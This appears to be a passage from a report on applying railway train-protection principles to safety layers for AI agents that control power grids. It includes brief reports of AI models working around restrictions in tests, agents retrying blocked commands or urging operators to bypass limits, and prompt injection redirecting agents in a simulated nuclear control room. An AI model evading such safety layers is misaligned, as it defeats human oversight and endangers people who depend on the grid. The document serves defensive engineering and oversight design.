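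Some evidence of this comes from outside industry. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) summarises a 2022 review by Green, who found that requiring human oversight of government algorithms generally failed to fix their flaws while making the algorithms look more legitimate. Those algorithms make decisions about people, so the finding applies only loosely to control rooms.

Crootof and colleagues recommend that regulators treat the person and the machine as one system, and they cite US railroad rules as a model. Those rules require designers of positive train control to assume that operators have imperfect memories and can take in only so much information. The equipment must promptly show operators what it has done and why, and must make mistakes easy to undo. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience. Under such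 a rule, a utility that relied on its operators to catch half of an AI agent's errors would have to record that figure and check it.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews earlier work on AI agents for power systems, including designs with gates and approvals, and finds that none of it tested them by corrupting the evidence that both the agent and its gate rely on. The tests therefore do not show what happens when the data are wrong, though the designs may work well when the data are right and the agent makes a mistake.

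### Five ways in which the analogy could fail

#### Whether anyone can list the hazards

ATP works because the hazards it guards against are few and well known, but an AI agent can fail in ways that no earlier controller did. Hunter and colleagues note that railway safety analysis reflects how existing technology fails, and that past accident rates are a less useful guide for systems that learn.

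The physical hazards of a power network are still fairly easy to name. Lines can overheat, voltage and frequency can leave their safe range, and connecting two parts of the network out of step can damage equipment. The number of possible situations is harder to deal with. A network with 40 lines that can each be open or closed has 2⁴⁰ possible layouts, about 1.1 trillion. Engineers cannot test them all beforehand, but the layer only has to check the layout the agent requests, as an interlocking checks a route when a signaller requests it.

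An agent could cut off a hospital without breaking any physical limit, so the layer would also need a list of customers that the agent may never disconnect. If the agent can also send email, buy power and write software, the list of hazards has no obvious end. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off that applies here: a system with a narrower range of tasks can often have more autonomy. The railway method carries over to an agent with a short, fixed list of commands, but not to one with a general computer account.

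#### Whether a safe state exists

When ATP cannot confirm that it is safe to proceed, it stops the train. A power network has no equivalent safe state to fall back on. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted about ten hours and killed at least eight people, according to Dalrymple.

The safe controller therefore has to keep the power on, and the simplest way is to hold every power station at its last setting. This works for a while. If the network has 120 megawatts (MW) of automatic reserve and demand is rising by 4 MW a minute, the reserve runs out after half an hour:

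120 ÷ 4 = 30 minutes

By then, conventional software or a person has to be running the network. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) requires this kind of fallback to lower levels of automation after a fault, down to people controlling individual actions. The fallback works only if the staff can still do the job. The closest railway case is a train stopped in a smoky tunnel.

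Blocking a command can also do harm. If a power line is overloaded and the layer cannot complete its check, blocking the agent's command to reduce the load leaves the line overloaded. A layer for a power network therefore needs a way to pass such cases to a person quickly, which ATP mostly does not need.

#### How fast harm develops

Time scales on a power network range from a fraction of a second to several hours. Relays have to deal with short circuits without waiting for an agent or a person. An overloaded line usually takes minutes to become dangerous, so a person has time to stop the agent if an alarm draws attention to the right line. Marot and colleagues note that switching a line is quick but starting a power station can take a few hours.

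The railway analogy is weaker at that slow end, where an agent can do harm by failing to act. A train that fails to set off rarely hurts anyone, so ATP only has to prevent movements. An agent that fails to start a power station at noon can cause a shortage at three o'clock without sending a dangerous command, so a layer that only blocks commands can't prevent it. Part of the remedy is to turn the duty to act into a limit. One of Dalrymple's examples is a rule that the network must always have a set number of minutes of backup power. The layer can check that continuously and alert the operators while there is still time to start a station.

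#### Whether the layer has its own sensors

At Fort Totten, the same faulty track circuit gave wrong data to both ATO and ATP. A gate that simulates the network has the same weakness if it uses the agent's data, because even an accurate simulation can give the wrong result when the data doesn't match the real network. Zheng and colleagues add that some safety conditions depend on physical states that no sensor measures, or on future events, so no monitor can check them directly. They want components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, instead of passing on a confident guess.

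#### Whether the agent can act on the layer

ATO has no goal that changing the signalling would serve and no means of changing it, but an AI agent may have both. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models sometimes worked around restrictions during tests and internal use in 2026, with minimal effect on the outside world. Anthropic regarded some earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests as more serious, but found that even in those the models had kept to their assigned exercises and had not tried to conceal their actions. So an agent does not have to be hostile to try to get around a safety layer, and may do so because the layer limits how it can complete its task.

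Outsiders can also give an agent a motive. Instructions hidden in a document can redirect an agent that reads it, a weakness ATO doesn't share because it doesn't read documents. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites a test in which attackers caused teams of AI agents running a simulated nuclear control room to lose critical safety functions.

Keeping the protection on separate hardware, as railways do, is necessary for AI agents too, but it only prevents an agent from interfering with the protection directly. An agent can still tell an operator that a limit is faulty and ask for a bypass. If the operator has only the agent's figures to go on, the separation achieves little. The *Governance-Aware* design partly addresses this by taking every number the operator sees from the network simulation, never from the agent's own text. At Shady Grove, a driver's ambiguous "35/35" reassured a controller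 even though the control centre's computer held better figures.

This difference changes the railway design more than the other four. A railway mainly has to protect its equipment from accidents, haste and sabotage, but a utility also has to assume that its own controller may look for a way around the layer. The utility therefore has to give the controller no login, network path or maintenance tool that leads to the layer.

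### An agent on a regional power network

Suppose an agent runs a region with 40 switchable lines and several power stations and large batteries. The table allocates each of the four powers for four kinds of work. The allocation is this report's own reasoning, and each cell ends with the railway finding it is based on.

| Work | Stop | Take over | Bypass the layer | Release after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
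| Routine set-points (output of power stations and batteries) | Any controller, without asking. *Shady Grove: a controller feared overruling the automation* | Any controller, with regular practice. *Washington planned to keep manual driving for slippery rail* | A controller may swap a faulty limit for a stricter fixed one. *ETCS override keeps a speed cap* | Automatic after a brief loss of data, otherwise a controller. *Metrorail trains restarted when the track cleared* |
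| Line switching | The layer, or any controller. *Interlockings refuse conflicting routes* | A controller, with the layer still checking. *Docklands agents usually drive with ATP active* | A controller and someone at the site, for one switch and a limited time. *Purley: a timer restored protection* | A controller, after a crew has checked the line. *Chatswood: a train left with an unsecured door* |
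| Changes to relay settings | Any controller or engineer. *Metrorail drivers could stop a train in danger whatever the control centre said* | Does not arise, since engineers make every change and the agent only suggests. *Track managers set the margins in ETCS* | An engineer with a controller's consent, one relay at a time, with a backup in service. *Wootton Bassett: one valve disabled two systems* | An engineer, after testing the whole protected section. *Fort Totten: a test near one end missed the fault* |
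| Restart after a blackout | Any controller or field crew. *96th Street: the flagger had no quick way to stop the train* | Controllers lead from the start and the agent advises. *Kelana Jaya: staff had no checklist for a rare double failure* | Only in ways planned beforehand, in a section cut off from the rest. *New York now keeps other trains away from a damaged one* | A controller, section by section, after confirmation from the site. *Kelana Jaya: a train left without accurate confirmation* |

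The agent has the most freedom over set-points because changes to them are frequent, mostly reversible and easy for the layer to check. It has the least freedom over relay settings because they are part of the protection.

Restart after a blackout is harder to allocate. Speed matters, and an agent could work out a restart sequence faster than a person. But many sensors and radio links may not work after a blackout, so the layer has poor information just when the agent has most to do. The first power stations to restart are also small compared with the load waiting for them, and reconnecting too many customers at once can bring the network down again. Every section would need the kind of confirmation that was missing at Kelana Jaya.

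An agent might plausibly act alone in line switching. During extreme fire weather, some utilities cut power to certain lines so that they cannot start a wildfire. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trained a language model to propose which other lines to open in response. The model may only open lines, not close them, and has a maximum number of switching actions. Software can check the proposed actions before anyone carries them out. These two limits resemble a movement authority because they set in advance how far the model may go.

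Suppose three identical lines supply a town, each able to carry 100 MW. One crosses dry forest, and the agent proposes to disconnect it. The meters show 60 MW on each line, 180 MW in total, so the other two would carry 90 MW each. The layer allows the command.

But the meters are reading 20 per cent low. The town is really using 225 MW, and the two remaining lines now carry 112.5 MW each. If the overload lasts, a relay with its own sensors disconnects one of them. The other then has to carry all 225 MW and trips too, so the town loses power even though the relays have protected the lines.

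An operator's approval probably would not have prevented this if the operator's screen took its figures from the same meters. The Metrorail drivers near Rosslyn could look through the windscreen, and an operator at a desk needs some equivalent. Here, that could be the town's own meter at the far end of the lines, which would show 225 MW while the screen showed 180 MW. The layer could also compare the two figures and block the command whenever they disagree.

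### Why the two failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose the agent proposes 20 switching actions a day, or 7,300 a year, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 7.3 dangerous proposals a year. If the layer misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000, it is tempting to multiply:

7,300 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0073 a year, or once in about 137 years

As with ATO and ATP, the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. False meter readings break that condition, because they cause the agent's mistake and hide it from the layer. Let *s* be the share of dangerous proposals that come from such a shared cause, and *m* the share of the others that the layer misses:

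dangerous commands carried out per year = 7.3 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

No measured value of *s* is available for agents on power networks, so the values below are assumptions.

| Shared cause (*s*) | Missed otherwise (*m*) | A dangerous command gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 137 years |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 2.7 years |
| 5% | 1 in 100,000 | Once in 2.7 years |
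| 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 23 years |

When the shared-cause fraction *s* is 5 per cent, simply multiplying the failure rates underestimates the rate of dangerous commands by a factor of about 50. Making the layer's own logic 100 times better would then barely reduce that rate. Giving the layer separate sensors, so that *s* falls to 0.5 per cent, would make dangerous commands more than eight times rarer. A second AI model that reviews the agent's proposals would not help with shared-cause failures if it read the same meters.

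Persistence can spoil the multiplication as well. ATO does not argue when ATP brakes the train. An agent whose command the layer has blocked may try a slightly different version, and then another. If the layer wrongly passes one dangerous version in 1,000, and its misses are independent, an agent that tries 100 versions has nearly a 10 per cent chance of getting one through:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

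If the layer locks the agent out after five refusals and calls an operator, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. British railways had the same problem with human drivers, known as "reset and continue".

### Is a railway too closed a world to teach anything?

A train moves forwards or backwards along one fenced line, so ATP can express almost everything that matters as a distance and a speed. An agent in a control room deals with weather, markets, faulty data, hostile outsiders and instructions in ordinary language. A critic could reasonably say that protection works on railways because the problem is easy, and that its success there doesn't predict whether it would work for an agent.

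The critic is partly right. Railways have struggled to automate open main lines, and a utility that gives an agent a general computer account is in a worse position than a railway. Railway experience cannot supply a formula for safe behaviour in such a setting.

Engineers made railways closed systems by adding fences, platform screens, interlockings and a short list of permitted commands. They did most of this before any trains ran without drivers. A utility can do some of the same for an AI agent by restricting the commands the agent can send to equipment, though it cannot control the weather. How far it can go in practice depends on the kind of work, which is why the table treats set-points and restart so differently.

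Many of the railway findings also have little to do with tracks. The failures at Shady Grove, Wootton Bassett and Kelana Jaya involved people, permissions and information, which power companies also have. Crootof and colleagues draw on nuclear reactors and medical devices alongside railroads for the same reason, but they caution that such detailed regulation is expensive and easiest to justify where failures can kill.

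### A test on a working network

People disagree about whether to trust a layer or have a person approve each action, and the answer depends on quantities that a utility could measure. The utility could start by connecting an agent and a layer to live data from a network, without letting either one operate anything. Operators would run the network as usual while the utility recorded each of the agent's proposals, the layer's decision and what the operators did.

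The most useful number would be *s*, the share of dangerous proposals in which the same false data mislead the layer. Waiting for natural cases would take too long. To be 95 per cent confident that *s* is below 1 per cent, the utility would need about 300 dangerous proposals without a single shared failure:

3 ÷ 0.01 = 300

At 7.3 natural cases a year, that would take 41 years. The utility would have to plant false readings in the copy of the data sent to the agent and the layer, while the operators kept the true readings. Planted faults cover only what someone has thought of, so it would be better to base them on past meter failures than to have engineers invent them. Several networks could also pool their natural cases.

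Meanwhile, a separate team should look for any route from the agent's account to the layer's settings. It should also give the agent ordinary tasks that the layer will block and record whether the agent stops and reports the problem or looks for a way around the block. The design would fail if even one route worked, however good its other results.

If the design passed, the agent could control small, real devices, such as the home batteries and car chargers in the SAGEflex project. These sit at the edge of the grid, where a single wrong command does little damage, though the agent would still need a cap on how many it may change at once. For half the weeks, chosen at random, an operator would approve each batch of commands. In the other weeks, the agent would act within the layer, and the operator could only stop it or take over. Throughout the trial, the utility would occasionally feed in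 a harmless false reading without telling the operators on duty, and record how often and how quickly anyone caught it.

If the operators caught faults that the layer missed, requiring their approval would be justified for that kind of work. If they approved nearly everything, including the planted errors, the utility would do better to spend the money on separate sensors. The answer might well differ between set-points and line switching, and a good result with car chargers would not establish who should restart a region after a blackout.
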